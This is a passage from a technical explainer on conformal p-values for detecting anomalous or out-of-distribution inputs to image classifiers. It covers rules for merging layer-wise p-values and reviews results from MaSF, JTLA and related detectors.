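This rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. A perfect classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss would therefore learn an optimal score without knowing γ. A real classifier has to learn the difference from limited data, which becomes harder as γ falls.

For validity, reordering the pool must not change the learned score function. Stopping training when the calibration inputs receive low scores, for example, would violate this condition, because it would not lower the scores of new normal inputs in the same way.

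The experiments used 5,000 normal examples and batches of 1,000 new inputs, each containing 100 anomalies. The methods limited the false discovery rate to 10%. With handwritten fours as normal images and nines as anomalies, AdaDetect with a small convolutional network caught 93% of the nines, while a deep SVDD using the same type of network caught 3%. A measure can therefore be much more powerful when it uses information about the actual anomalies.

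The choice of classifier still mattered. AdaDetect with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) caught 99% of anomalies in a table of space-shuttle measurements but only 3% of the nines. The method also needs a sizeable batch with enough anomalies and must train a new classifier for each batch, so it is a poor fit for a car that has to check each image immediately.

### Using labelled anomalies

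When labelled anomalies are available, such as a bank's records of past fraud or a hospital's scans of rare tumours, the obvious approach is to train a classifier to distinguish them from normal inputs and use its output as the non-conformity score. The false-alarm bound holds as long as the calibration set contains only normal inputs that were not used to train the classifier. The labelled anomalies can come from any distribution, because the rank argument does not involve them.

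Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, show that training a classifier on labelled anomalies is not always better than ignoring the labels. They computed ResNet-50 features for images of ten animal species, treating hamsters and guinea pigs as normal. One-class methods, which learn only from normal data, tended to have more power when there were few labelled anomalies. Classifiers did poorly when normal images greatly outnumbered labelled anomalies, but could do better when the numbers were more balanced. On two medical datasets with only six features each, classifiers tended to do better.

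Their own method compares a new input with normal calibration inputs to get one p-value, u₀, and with held-out anomalies to get another, u₁. It combines them in the ratio u₀/u₁, which is small when the input looks unusual for a normal input but ordinary for an anomaly. For example, an input with u₀ = 0.10 and u₁ = 0.50 has a ratio of 0.2. If u₁ were 0.02, the input would look much less like a known anomaly, and the ratio would be 5.

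The ratio is not a valid p-value, so the method also computes it for every calibration input, treating each in turn as the new one, and ranks the new input's ratio among the calibration ratios. A small ratio suggests an anomaly here, so the final p-value is based on the number of calibration inputs whose ratios are no larger than the new input's.

Liang and colleagues also use the data to choose among many measures, selecting the one that best separates the labelled anomalies from a group made up of the calibration inputs and the new input. The choice must not depend on the order of the inputs in that group. This keeps a normal new input exchangeable with the calibration inputs, even though the procedure uses all of them. In a simulation with up to 100 measures, calibrating all of them and keeping the one that flagged the most new inputs pushed the false-alarm rate above the chosen 10%.

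The same procedure can correct a measure that gives anomalies less extreme scores than normal inputs. In one simulation with 1,000 features, every one-class method tried had this problem, as in the earlier example of distances that are too small, and ordinary conformal tests based on those scores had no power. With some labelled anomalies, the procedure can detect the reversal and change the sign of the score, which makes the same features useful. Without any labelled anomalies, the user would see a correct false-alarm rate and have no sign that the detector was missing almost every anomaly.

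## How can tests on many layers be combined without losing the guarantee?

A detector that reads several layers can compute a conformal p-value from each one. Each p-value is valid by itself, but acting on the smallest one breaks the guarantee. Suppose a detector reads ten layers and flags an input if any of the ten p-values is at most 0.05. If the layers were independent, a normal input would pass all ten tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the detector would flag about 40% of normal inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for this false alarm rate with m independent layers and a threshold of ε, 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which approaches 1 as m grows.

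Layers in a real network are dependent because each one computes its features from those of earlier layers. A picture with an odd texture, for example, may produce unusual features in several layers at once. The false-alarm rate of the ten-layer rule could be anywhere from 5%, if the layers always agree, to 50%, if no two of them ever raise a false alarm on the same input. A user rarely knows where in this range the rate falls for a given network.

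The user can restore the guarantee by combining the layers into one score and then calibrating that score, or by calibrating each layer separately and merging the p-values with a rule that has a proven bound.

### Combining the layers before calibration

The rank argument behind conformal p-values works for any fixed function of the input. The sum of the scores from several layers is such a function, so the user can calibrate it like any other score. Dependence between layers cannot harm validity, because it affects the calibration sums in the same way as the test sum.

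For example, a detector might score an input by −2 times the sum of the logarithms of ten layer-wise p-values. A threshold of 31.4 would flag 5% of normal inputs if the layers were independent, but 21% if they were exact copies of one another. In the second case, calibration on a large held-out set would raise the threshold to about 59.9 and bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, even if the user did not know that the layers were copies.

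*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) is an early detector of this kind. At each layer, it finds the k training images whose features are most similar to those of the new image x. The non-conformity score for a candidate label j is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. If 20, 10, 2 and 0 of an image's neighbours in four layers are not labelled "horse", its score for "horse" is 32.

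The method scores each calibration image with its true label. It then computes a p-value for every candidate label of the new image and predicts the label with the largest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel call this p-value the credibility of the prediction. Low credibility means no label fits the image well, which suggests an anomaly.

An image's credibility is the largest of its p-values over the possible labels. Flagging an image when its credibility is at most ε is a valid test. A normal image's p-value for its true label is at most ε with probability at most ε, and its credibility is never smaller than that p-value, so the test flags a normal image with probability at most ε. This argument requires adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, which the published formula does not do.

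If the layers' scores are simply added, the layer whose scores vary most dominates the total. Haroush and colleagues avoid this by putting all layers on a common scale. They reduce each channel's feature map to one number and use training images to measure how extreme that number is. They then combine the channels within each layer, convert the result into a p-value using the training images again, and combine the layers into a final score. The intermediate p-values are not valid, because the network was trained on the same images. The guarantee still holds because Haroush and colleagues calibrate the final score on images not used in training.

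The tests compare an image with one class at a time, but the true class of a new image is unknown. To test whether the image belongs to any class, the method computes a p-value for each class and takes the largest, which preserves the guarantee for the same reason as in the credibility test. Testing only the predicted class is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. If the network's accuracy is A, the bound on the false-alarm rate is then εA + (1 − A). With an accuracy of 95% and ε = 0.05, this is 9.75%.

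The extra false alarms can occur because the method groups calibration images by true class but new images by predicted class. A user can remove this mismatch by grouping the calibration images by predicted class as well. The usual guarantee then holds within each group, and the test treats an ordinary image as normal even when the network misclassifies it.

As with any other setting, the user must choose the layers and their weights without using the calibration set.

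### Merging p-values

A merging function turns K valid p-values into one valid p-value. Merging is useful when the layers have different calibration sets, or when the user wants a separate p-value for each layer. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) studies merging functions that remain valid under any dependence between the p-values.

Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest of the K p-values by K. The result is at most ε only if at least one p-value is at most ε/K. Each p-value is that small with probability at most ε/K, so the probability that any of them is that small is at most ε, however the p-values depend on each other.

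The average of several valid p-values is not generally a valid p-value. Suppose p₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and p₂ equals 0.10 − p₁ when p₁ is at most 0.10 and equals p₁ otherwise. Both are valid, but their average is exactly 0.05 10% of the time, while a valid p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Vovk and Wang credit Ludger Rüschendorf with proving in 1982 that doubling the average gives a valid p-value, however many p-values are averaged.

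The arithmetic mean belongs to a family of averages,

M_r = ((p₁^r + … + p_K^r)/K)^(1/r).

The arithmetic mean corresponds to r = 1, the harmonic mean to r = −1, and the geometric mean to the limit as r approaches 0. A lower r gives small p-values more influence but requires a larger multiplier. The two extremes are Bonferroni's rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by K, and the largest p-value, which needs no multiplier.

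The table shows the results of applying these and other rules to two sets of three p-values. In set A, (0.004, 0.20, 0.30), one layer gives strong evidence of an anomaly. In set B, (0.03, 0.04, 0.05), all three give moderate evidence. p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, and H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Rule | Merged p-value | Dependence allowed | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | K × smallest p-value | any | 0.012 | 0.090 |
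| Hommel | H_K × smallest value of (K/k)p₍ₖ₎ | any | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 × mean | any | 0.336 | 0.080 |
| Geometric mean | e × mean (2.52 × mean for K = 3) | any | 0.157 | 0.099 |
| Harmonic mean | a_K × mean (2.75 × mean for K = 3) | any | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| Maximum | largest p-value | any | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| Simes | smallest value of (K/k)p₍ₖ₎ | none, or a form of positive dependence | 0.012 | 0.050 |
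| Fisher | chi-squared tail probability of −2 Σ ln pᵢ | none | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Cauchy | 1/2 − arctan(T)/π | exact for independent or identical p-values | 0.012 | 0.038 |

At ε = 0.05, Bonferroni's rule flags set A, but the doubled mean does not. Neither flags set B, although each of the three layers would flag it on its own. Of the rules in the table that are valid under any dependence between layers, only the maximum flags set B.

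Fisher's method gives set B a much smaller p-value because it treats the three layers as independent evidence. If x is the product of the p-values and L = −ln x, the merged value is

x × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(K−1)/(K−1)!).

For set B, x is 0.00006 and the sum in brackets is 57.97, which gives 0.0035. If the layers mostly repeat one another, the three p-values provide little more evidence than a single p-value of about 0.04, so Fisher's result is more than ten times too small. Li and colleagues use the standard chi-squared threshold for Fisher's method, so the usual proof does not cover their detector when layers are dependent.

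### The constants for the harmonic mean and the Cauchy rule

The smallest valid multiplier for the harmonic mean is a_K = (y + K)²/((y + 1)K), where y is the positive solution of

y² = K((y + 1)ln(y + 1) − y).

For three p-values, y is about 1.817 and the multiplier a₃ is about 2.75. For ten, the multiplier is about 4.56. A table in Vovk and Wang lists 2.499 for K = 3 under the heading a_K, but this is a₃ divided by ln 3. Using it as the multiplier gives p-values that are too small. A simpler multiplier, e ln K, is valid for every K above 2 and equals 2.99 for three p-values.

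The ratio a_K/ln K approaches 1 as K grows, but it is still 1.51 at K = 400. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses ln K as the multiplier when merging p-values from three layers of a language model. For K = 3, ln K is only 1.10, so the false-alarm rate could reach 2.5ε under the worst possible dependence. Real layers may never come close to that case, but a guarantee for arbitrary dependence has to cover it.

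The Cauchy rule computes T = Σ wᵢ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If a p-value is uniform, its tangent follows the standard Cauchy distribution. A weighted average of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution, and so does an average of identical copies, so the rule is exact when the p-values are independent or all equal.

The Cauchy rule does not have this guarantee under every form of dependence between layers. When p is small, the tangent is close to 1/(πp), so the rule with equal weights behaves like a harmonic mean without a multiplier. For three layers and a small ε, the worst-case false-alarm rate is therefore about 2.7ε. The rule is also strongly influenced by layers where an input looks extremely normal. With equal weights, a p-value of 0.999 cancels one of 0.001. A conformal p-value can be exactly 1, which makes T negative infinity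 and prevents an alarm regardless of the p-values from other layers.

### Choosing a merging rule

Vovk and Wang compared the rules in simulations. Each test used a sample to check whether a normal distribution had mean zero, and different tests could share data. Bonferroni's rule was the most powerful when the tests were almost independent. The arithmetic mean did well when the tests used mostly the same data, and the geometric mean did fairly well in most settings. The harmonic mean and the maximum almost always did poorly. The dependence between tests on different layers of a network probably falls between almost independent and mostly shared data, so this comparison does not identify one best rule for combining them.

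According to *Testing with p\*-values* (2020), Bonferroni's rule is admissible. This means that if another rule valid under arbitrary dependence gives a smaller merged p-value than Bonferroni's for some sets of p-values, it gives a larger one for others.

The user must choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because picking the rule that gives the smallest result for each input would cause too many false alarms. A user who cannot decide between two rules can apply both and double the smaller result, which is Bonferroni's correction applied to the rules. Doing this with Bonferroni's rule and the maximum gives 0.024 for set A and 0.10 for set B.

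Weights can reflect a prior belief that some layers are more informative. Twice the weighted arithmetic mean of the layers' p-values is a valid p-value for any weights. If one weight w exceeds 1/2, multiplying by 1/w instead of 2 is enough. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged p-value is p₁ + 0.125(p₂ + p₃), which is only slightly larger than p₁ when p₂ and p₃ are small.

Guarding against every possible dependence between layers makes the test stricter than necessary under ordinary dependence. With three independent layers and ε = 0.05, the doubled mean of the p-values flags only 0.007% of normal inputs. If the layers always give the same p-value, it flags 2.5%. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that averages need no multiplier when the p-values are identical. If the user treats the mean as a combined score and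 calibrates it on held-out inputs, the false-alarm rate is close to 5% in both cases. This is a strong reason to combine the layers before calibrating when they can all use the same calibration inputs.

Merging can also require more calibration data. Bonferroni's rule with K layers can raise an alarm only if each layer has at least K/ε − 1 calibration inputs. With ten layers and ε = 0.01, that is 999 inputs, while a single combined score needs 99.

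### The adjusted Benjamini–Hochberg test

Researchers usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which of many hypotheses to reject. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapt it to test one input with K scores, which may come from different layers and different measures, such as Mahalanobis distances and Gram-matrix deviations. The original procedure sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with iε/K. Flagging the input when any p-value is at or below its threshold is equivalent to Simes' rule.

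These thresholds are valid if the p-values are independent or have a property called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a larger p-value for one test never makes the others likely to be smaller. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values for different, independent inputs have this property when they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be high, all the new inputs tend to get larger p-values.

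The proof does not extend to p-values from several layers of one input. These p-values depend on one another through the input, and the dependence can be negative. For instance, a very dark image might have an unusual score in an early layer but an especially ordinary score in a later layer where few filters respond. Conformal calibration within each layer does not prevent this.

Magesh and colleagues therefore lower the thresholds by two factors. The first, H_K, comes from work by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli in 2001 and allows for any dependence. The second, 1 + η, allows for an unlucky calibration set, where η is a positive number that the user chooses. The new threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is

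iε / (K × H_K × (1 + η)).

This is Hommel's rule with an extra factor of 1 + η. For five scores, ε = 0.1 and η = 1, the thresholds range from 0.0044 to 0.0219. Without the corrections they would range from 0.02 to 0.10.

The extra factor provides calibration-conditional validity, meaning that the false-alarm guarantee holds for the calibration set actually drawn, except with probability at most δ. The proof by Magesh and colleagues uses the probability that a normal input's p-value for a given score is at or below a given threshold. This probability depends on the calibration set and follows the Beta distribution. There are K² such probabilities, one for each pair of score and threshold. If none is more than 1 + η times its threshold, the overall false-alarm rate is at most ε. The calibration set must be large enough that each probability exceeds this limit with a chance of at most δ/K².

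With δ = 0.1, the five-score example needs about 2,500 calibration inputs, and eleven scores with the same settings need about 10,600. The experiments with eleven scores used 5,000 calibration images from the training part of each dataset, which the pretrained networks had probably been trained on. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed within the bound for both datasets and both networks tested.

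In the five-score example, this guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate to ε/(1 + η), or 5%, although the user allowed 10%. With one combined score and the same 2,500 inputs, a threshold set using the Beta law has the same kind of guarantee and an average false-alarm rate of about 9.2%. Higher p-value thresholds would let the test catch more anomalies, provided the combined score ranks them well.

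Magesh and colleagues give an example in which a combined score cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. Suppose two scores are independent and follow N(0,1) for normal inputs. For anomalies, the first has mean 1 and the second has mean −1, with the same variances. The sum of the scores then has the same distribution for anomalies as for normal inputs, so a test based on the sum at ε = 0.05 catches only 5% of anomalies, the same as its false-alarm rate. The uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg test, which is valid here because the scores are independent, catches about 17%.

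If both means are 1, the sum does better, catching about 41% of anomalies while the Benjamini–Hochberg test catches about 32%. The example is therefore a reason to avoid summing when the direction of the shift is unknown, but not to avoid combined scores in general. Calibrating the larger of the two scores catches about 17% of the first kind of anomaly, the same as the Benjamini–Hochberg test. A user who knew that anomalies raise the first score and lower the second could use the difference between the scores and catch 41%.

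### Why JTLA's output is not a valid p-value

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, propose a layer-wise detector named JTLA. Like Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, it examines the labels of an input's nearest neighbours at each layer. Its score for a layer is

Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ/(kπᵢ)),

where kᵢ is the number of the k neighbours with label i and πᵢ is the usual share of that label for inputs with the same predicted class. Suppose normal images predicted as horses usually have nine horses and one deer among ten neighbours. An image with that mix scores 0, while one with five horses and five deer scores 5.1.

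JTLA converts these scores into estimated p-values for single layers and, optionally, for pairs of layers. It then combines the p-values by adding either their logarithms or their reciprocals. For OOD inputs, the final score is the negative logarithm of the combined value. For adversarial images, JTLA also checks whether the input looks ordinary for a class other than the predicted one, because an adversarial image usually started as a normal member of another class.

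Haroush and colleagues point out that the final output is not a valid p-value because the method ignores the dependence between layers. The formulas would also fail with independent layers:

- Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the p-values. Without Fisher's conversion, the product of three independent uniform p-values is at most 0.05 for 42% of normal inputs.
- Adding reciprocals and inverting the sum gives a number smaller than the smallest p-value. Comparing it with ε would cause at least as many false alarms as flagging an input when any layer rejects.
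- The value for a pair of layers is the probability that a normal input scores at least as high in both. For two independent layers this is the product of their p-values, which is at most 0.05 for 20% of normal inputs.

JTLA sets a threshold by measuring how many normal inputs the final score would flag, rather than comparing the combined value directly with ε. This could have made the combined test valid, but Raghuram and colleagues set the threshold with the same normal data they use to estimate the label shares and p-values. The final scores of stored and new inputs are therefore not exchangeable, and the conformal proof does not apply.

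A second version of JTLA combines the layer scores into one vector and measures its distance from the vectors of normal inputs. This can reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a high score in one layer and a low score in another when the two normally rise together. This version has the same calibration problem if the reference vectors also serve as calibration data.

Calibrating the final score on separate normal data would turn either version into an ordinary conformal test, whatever the dependence between the layers.

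## Do more layers raise power in image classifiers?

Calibrating the final score keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen limit, however many layers a detector uses. Whether extra layers help detect more anomalies depends on how many of them respond to the anomaly and how strongly the layers depend on one another.

### A calculation with 20 layers

Suppose a detector reads 20 layers, each layer's score follows N(0,1) for normal inputs, and ε is 0.05. One kind of anomaly raises the score of a single layer by 2 standard deviations and leaves the other 19 unchanged. A test on that layer alone catches 64% of these anomalies. Bonferroni's rule over all 20 layers requires at least one p-value of 0.0025 or lower, so a score has to exceed 2.81 instead of 1.645, and power falls to 25%. Adding up the 20 scores gives even lower power, because the random variation of the 19 uninformative layers hides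 the shift in the remaining one.

Another kind of anomaly raises all 20 scores by 0.5. A test on any single layer detects only 13% of these anomalies, but a test on the sum detects 72% if the layers are independent. The shifts add up to 10, while the standard deviation of the sum is only √20, or about 4.5.

Correlation removes most of this gain. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises to 14.5 and power drops to 17%. As the number of layers grows, the shift in the sum levels off at 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71 standard deviations, so power stays below 18%.

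| Effect of the anomaly | One affected layer alone | Bonferroni, 20 layers | Calibrated sum, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer shifts by 2, independent layers | 64% | 25% | 12% |
| All layers shift by 0.5, independent layers | 13% | 19% | 72% |
| All layers shift by 0.5, correlation 0.5 | 13% | 11% | 17% |

Correlation between layers can also help detect anomalies. If only one layer shifts by 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the other 19 layers help predict that layer's normal score. Subtracting 0.95 times their average from its score removes much of the normal variation, and a test on the difference detects 87% of the anomalies. However, the user has to know which layer the anomaly will affect to build this test.

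### The Max-Simes-Fisher detector

The main evidence that many layers can help comes from the detector that Haroush and colleagues call MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. It reads every convolutional and fully connected layer of a trained classifier and tests whether a new image belongs to the class that the network predicted:

1. Reduce each channel's feature map to its largest value.
2. Compare this value with the values for training images of the predicted class. The channel's p-value is small if the value is unusually high or unusually low, since anomalies can appear on either side.
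3. Combine the channel p-values within each layer by Simes' rule.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of their values.
5. Compare the result with the results for held-out images of the same class to get the final p-value.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels and its three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0012 and 0.0015. Simes' rule multiplies them by 64, 32 and 21.3, which gives 0.064, 0.038 and 0.032. If no other channel gives a lower result, the layer's value is 0.032, which adds 6.9 to Fisher's statistic. A layer with uniformly distributed p-values adds 2 on average.

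MaSF tests only the predicted class, so its false-alarm bound is 9.75% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and ε = 0.05. Lowering ε cannot bring this bound below 5%, the classifier's error rate. With 99% accuracy, an ε of 0.04 would keep the bound just under 5%. Testing every class and using the largest p-value brings the bound back to ε, but it can reduce power, because an anomaly goes undetected if it looks ordinary for even one class.

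### What the ablations found

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on ResNet-34 and DenseNet, a network whose layers pass their features directly to many later layers. They used versions of each network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each version on three collections of OOD images, for 18 combinations. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, MaSF caught 96.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 46.7% for softmax confidence, 86.1% for an earlier Mahalanobis detector and 94.9% for the Gram-matrix detector. MaSF's worst result was 83.7%, for house numbers shown to a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

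When MaSF used only one layer, its best average was 64.7%, and the results varied much more between combinations. This is a large difference, but the single-layer versions tested only three positions, all near the end of the network. The experiment therefore shows that all layers together beat those late positions, without ruling out that an earlier layer alone would have done better.

The choice of how to combine the evidence also mattered.

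| Across layers | Within layers | Each feature map | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | maximum | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | maximum | 95.3% |
| Simes | Simes | maximum | 95.3% |
| Simes | Fisher | maximum | 90.1% |
| Fisher | Simes | average | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | average | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | average | 87.9% |
| Simes | Fisher | average | 80.1% |

Taking the maximum of each feature map instead of the average added 5 to 10 points in every pairing. A pattern in one corner of an image can produce a high maximum while barely changing the average.

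Fisher's rule worked better than Simes' across layers, which fits the case in the calculation where an anomaly affects many layers a little. Within layers, Simes' rule did better, which could mean that few channels react or that the channels are strongly correlated. Another experiment makes correlation the more likely explanation. With a random tenth of the channels in each layer, MaSF still detected 95.2% of OOD images, and with a twentieth it detected 94.5%. If only a few channels had reacted, discarding most of the channels at random should have lowered the detection rate more.

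Selecting channels at random helped a Mahalanobis version of the detector. With a separate covariance matrix for each class, this version detected none of the OOD images shown to the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate the matrices well. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the detection rates on the three OOD collections to between 41.5% and 82.9%.

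Another ablation tested components of the Gram-matrix detector. A simplified version caught 54.6% of OOD images without the step that measures deviations from the normal range, and 89.3% with it. Replacing the Gram matrices with channel maxima then raised the average to 91.7%, although the Gram matrices did better on some combinations. Comparing each channel with its own normal range therefore seems to matter more than recording which channels respond together.

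MaSF did worse on DenseNet (95.2% on average) than on ResNet-34 (97.7%). In ResNet-34 the correlation between layers fades quickly with distance, but in DenseNet even distant layers remain correlated. This correlation makes the Fisher statistic vary more among normal images, as the sum did in the third row of the first table. Haroush and colleagues tried sorting the layers into groups with low internal correlation, using Fisher's rule within groups and Simes' rule between them, but this improved the results only marginally.

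The extra layers take some computing time. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for portable devices, computing the MaSF statistic for one image took 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 12.4 milliseconds for the network itself. The Mahalanobis distances took 28.7 milliseconds, and the Gram-matrix scores took 394 milliseconds.

### Do the published results keep the guarantee?

For the headline results, Haroush and colleagues matched earlier papers by estimating all the distributions of normal scores, including the one for the final calibration, from the network's training images. They then set the threshold to flag 5% of the normal test images. This compares the power of several detectors fairly, but it is not a valid conformal test and does not guarantee the threshold's false-alarm rate on new images.

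A separate experiment in the appendix, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, used 800 held-out images per class to calibrate the final score and another 200 to check the p-values, which followed the expected uniform distribution. The detection rate averaged 98.1% over the 12 combinations, the same as the headline figures for those combinations. Proper calibration therefore caused practically no loss of power here. The experiment left out CIFAR-100, the most difficult of the three training sets, because it had too few held-out images per class.

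### Nearest-neighbour distances at every layer

Li and colleagues tested whether other scores also benefit from using several layers. They computed the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour at different depths of a ResNet-18, converted the distances to p-values and compared five ways of combining them. On CIFAR-10, using only the last layer missed an average of 24.09% of the images in five out-of-distribution collections, while combining the layers with Fisher's method missed 7.47%. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate fell from 67.84% to 34.76%.

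The chi-squared threshold for Fisher's rule assumes independent layers, so some of the apparent gain could come from extra false alarms. This is probably not the main explanation, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose, from 95.78% to 96.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.37% to 93.27% on CIFAR-100.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule is a stricter form of Benjamini–Hochberg, so at a fixed alarm level it misses at least as many anomalies. Yet its reported miss rate on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower, at 10.64% against 10.72%. This would make sense, and the comparison would be reasonable, if Li and colleagues adjusted each rule's threshold to accept about 95% of normal images.

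The gains were much smaller on MSDNet, a network with five exits that each produce a classification. Combining the exits with Fisher's rule reduced the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 from 50.20% to 48.80% for softmax confidence and from 32.00% to 29.12% for the energy score. On house numbers, it raised the miss rate for both scores, from 34.09% to 40.02% for energy. All five exits are trained to recognise the same classes, so their scores may be more redundant than feature distances at different depths.

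### Combining up to eleven scores

Magesh and colleagues tested their adjusted Benjamini–Hochberg rule on a combination of different kinds of scores. For ResNet-34, they used Mahalanobis distances and Gram-matrix deviations from five layers each, plus the energy score. For DenseNet, they used the same kinds of scores but only four layers, for a total of nine scores. The table gives detection rates at a 10% false alarm rate for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

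| Scores | ResNet-34, house numbers | ResNet-34, ImageNet | DenseNet, house numbers | DenseNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 76.8% | 42.4% | 94.9% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 82.8% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 82.8% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 87.9% | 96.9% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Mahalanobis and energy | 91.9% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Mahalanobis and Gram | 96.2% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
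| All three kinds | 97.1% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

Adding scores sometimes reduced power. On DenseNet, adding the Gram scores to the Mahalanobis scores lowered the detection rate for ImageNet pictures from 95.2% to 92.8%. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the four Mahalanobis scores alone detected 97.6% of anomalies, while all nine scores detected 95.2%. These losses are small compared with the worst failures of individual scores, and the main benefit of combining scores here is protection against choosing a bad one. On DenseNet, the energy score detected 97% of LSUN scenes but only 42% of SVHN house numbers, while the full combination detected at least 94.6% of every OOD collection.

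In the experiment, Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth layers of ResNet-34 often caught scenes and ImageNet pictures but seldom caught house numbers. The fourth layer was better at catching house numbers. A user who chose one layer by testing it on scenes could therefore miss many house numbers.

A simple vote, which flagged an image if at least half of the scores exceeded their thresholds, caught 81.1% of house numbers on ResNet-34, compared with 97.1% for the adjusted rule. Voting ignores how extreme a score is, so two very small p-values cannot outweigh nine ordinary ones. Fisher's rule also combines evidence from all layers, but gives extreme p-values more influence.

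These comparisons fix the actual false-alarm rate at 10%. The thresholds that guarantee a limit on false alarms can be stricter. They gave false-alarm rates close to the limit for ResNet-34 trained on SVHN but further below it for DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, so the guaranteed test would probably have caught fewer anomalies with DenseNet than these comparisons show.

### Why similar anomalies favour late layers

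Most OOD images in these experiments look quite unlike the normal ones. The results change when either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the normal set and the other is the OOD set. These two datasets differ mainly in which objects they show.

Early layers detect edges, colours and simple textures, which normal and OOD images share. Scores from these layers therefore have nearly the same distribution for both, like the 19 unaffected layers in the calculation. Later layers respond to larger patterns that help the network tell its classes apart, and an unfamiliar object is more likely to produce unusual activations there.

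For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Haroush and colleagues found that MaSF detected only 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false-alarm rate, while random alarms would have detected 5%. Softmax confidence detected 17.6%, which is still poor but three times as many. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, MaSF detected 32.4% of CIFAR-100 images and softmax confidence 33.7%.

They also tried giving the final layer more weight in Fisher's statistic. The weights add up to 1, and the other layers share the rest equally.

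| Detector | 18 standard combinations | Four combinations of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MaSF, final layer weighted 0.05 | 96.7% | 17.3% |
| MaSF, final layer weighted 0.10 | 96.8% | 20.2% |
| MaSF, final layer weighted 0.25 | 94.2% | 23.2% |
| MaSF, final layer weighted 0.50 | 72.2% | 23.1% |
| MaSF, final layer weighted 0.75 | 58.1% | 22.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 46.8% | 27.6% |

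A weight of 0.10 did not worsen results on the standard combinations, and 0.25 gave better results on the similar images but slightly worse ones elsewhere. On average, no weight matched softmax confidence on the similar images. The steep fall at 0.50 is partly due to ties. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, so many normal images shared the lowest possible p-value in the final layer that the detector could not raise an alarm at 5%, and its detection rate fell to zero.

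How images are prepared can greatly affect the detection rate, even when they show different things from the training data. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected 97.2% of LSUN scenes when the images had been shrunk to the network's input size, but 47.8% when they had been cropped. On Places365, another collection of scenes, MaSF detected 21.7% and softmax confidence 28.3%. Shrinking and cropping change both the visible content and the fine texture, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. But a detector that uses early layers may be detecting traces of the resizing, and the 96.4% average includes shrunken images in two of the three OOD collections for each network.

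### Picking the best layer with hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to every hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, treating each layer's values as logits. The next table gives AUROC for the usual energy score, the best hidden layer on each OOD collection, and two methods that combine the energies of all layers. "Similar images" is the average for CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

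| Score | Similar images | Places365 | House numbers | Textures | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.58 | 89.25 | 91.79 | 89.47 | 94.32 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen afterwards | 90.25 | 92.13 | 98.46 | 93.50 | 99.89 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53 | 63.73 | 94.25 | 93.32 | 99.05 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.09 | 86.01 | 89.64 | 87.46 | 92.81 |

At least one hidden layer always did better than the logits, but choosing it required the OOD labels. In some layers, anomalies had lower energy than normal images instead of higher, and the evaluation used whichever direction worked. The best of dozens of layers in either direction will look good partly by luck, so these figures are an upper limit on what a user could achieve by choosing one layer.

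Combining all layers gave mixed results. The Mahalanobis distance beat the logits on house numbers, textures and handwritten digits, but did far worse on scenes and similar images. An older detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers reached only 60.43 on similar images and 73.90 on the other four collections. Using every layer therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and whether it helps can depend on the score and the combination rule.

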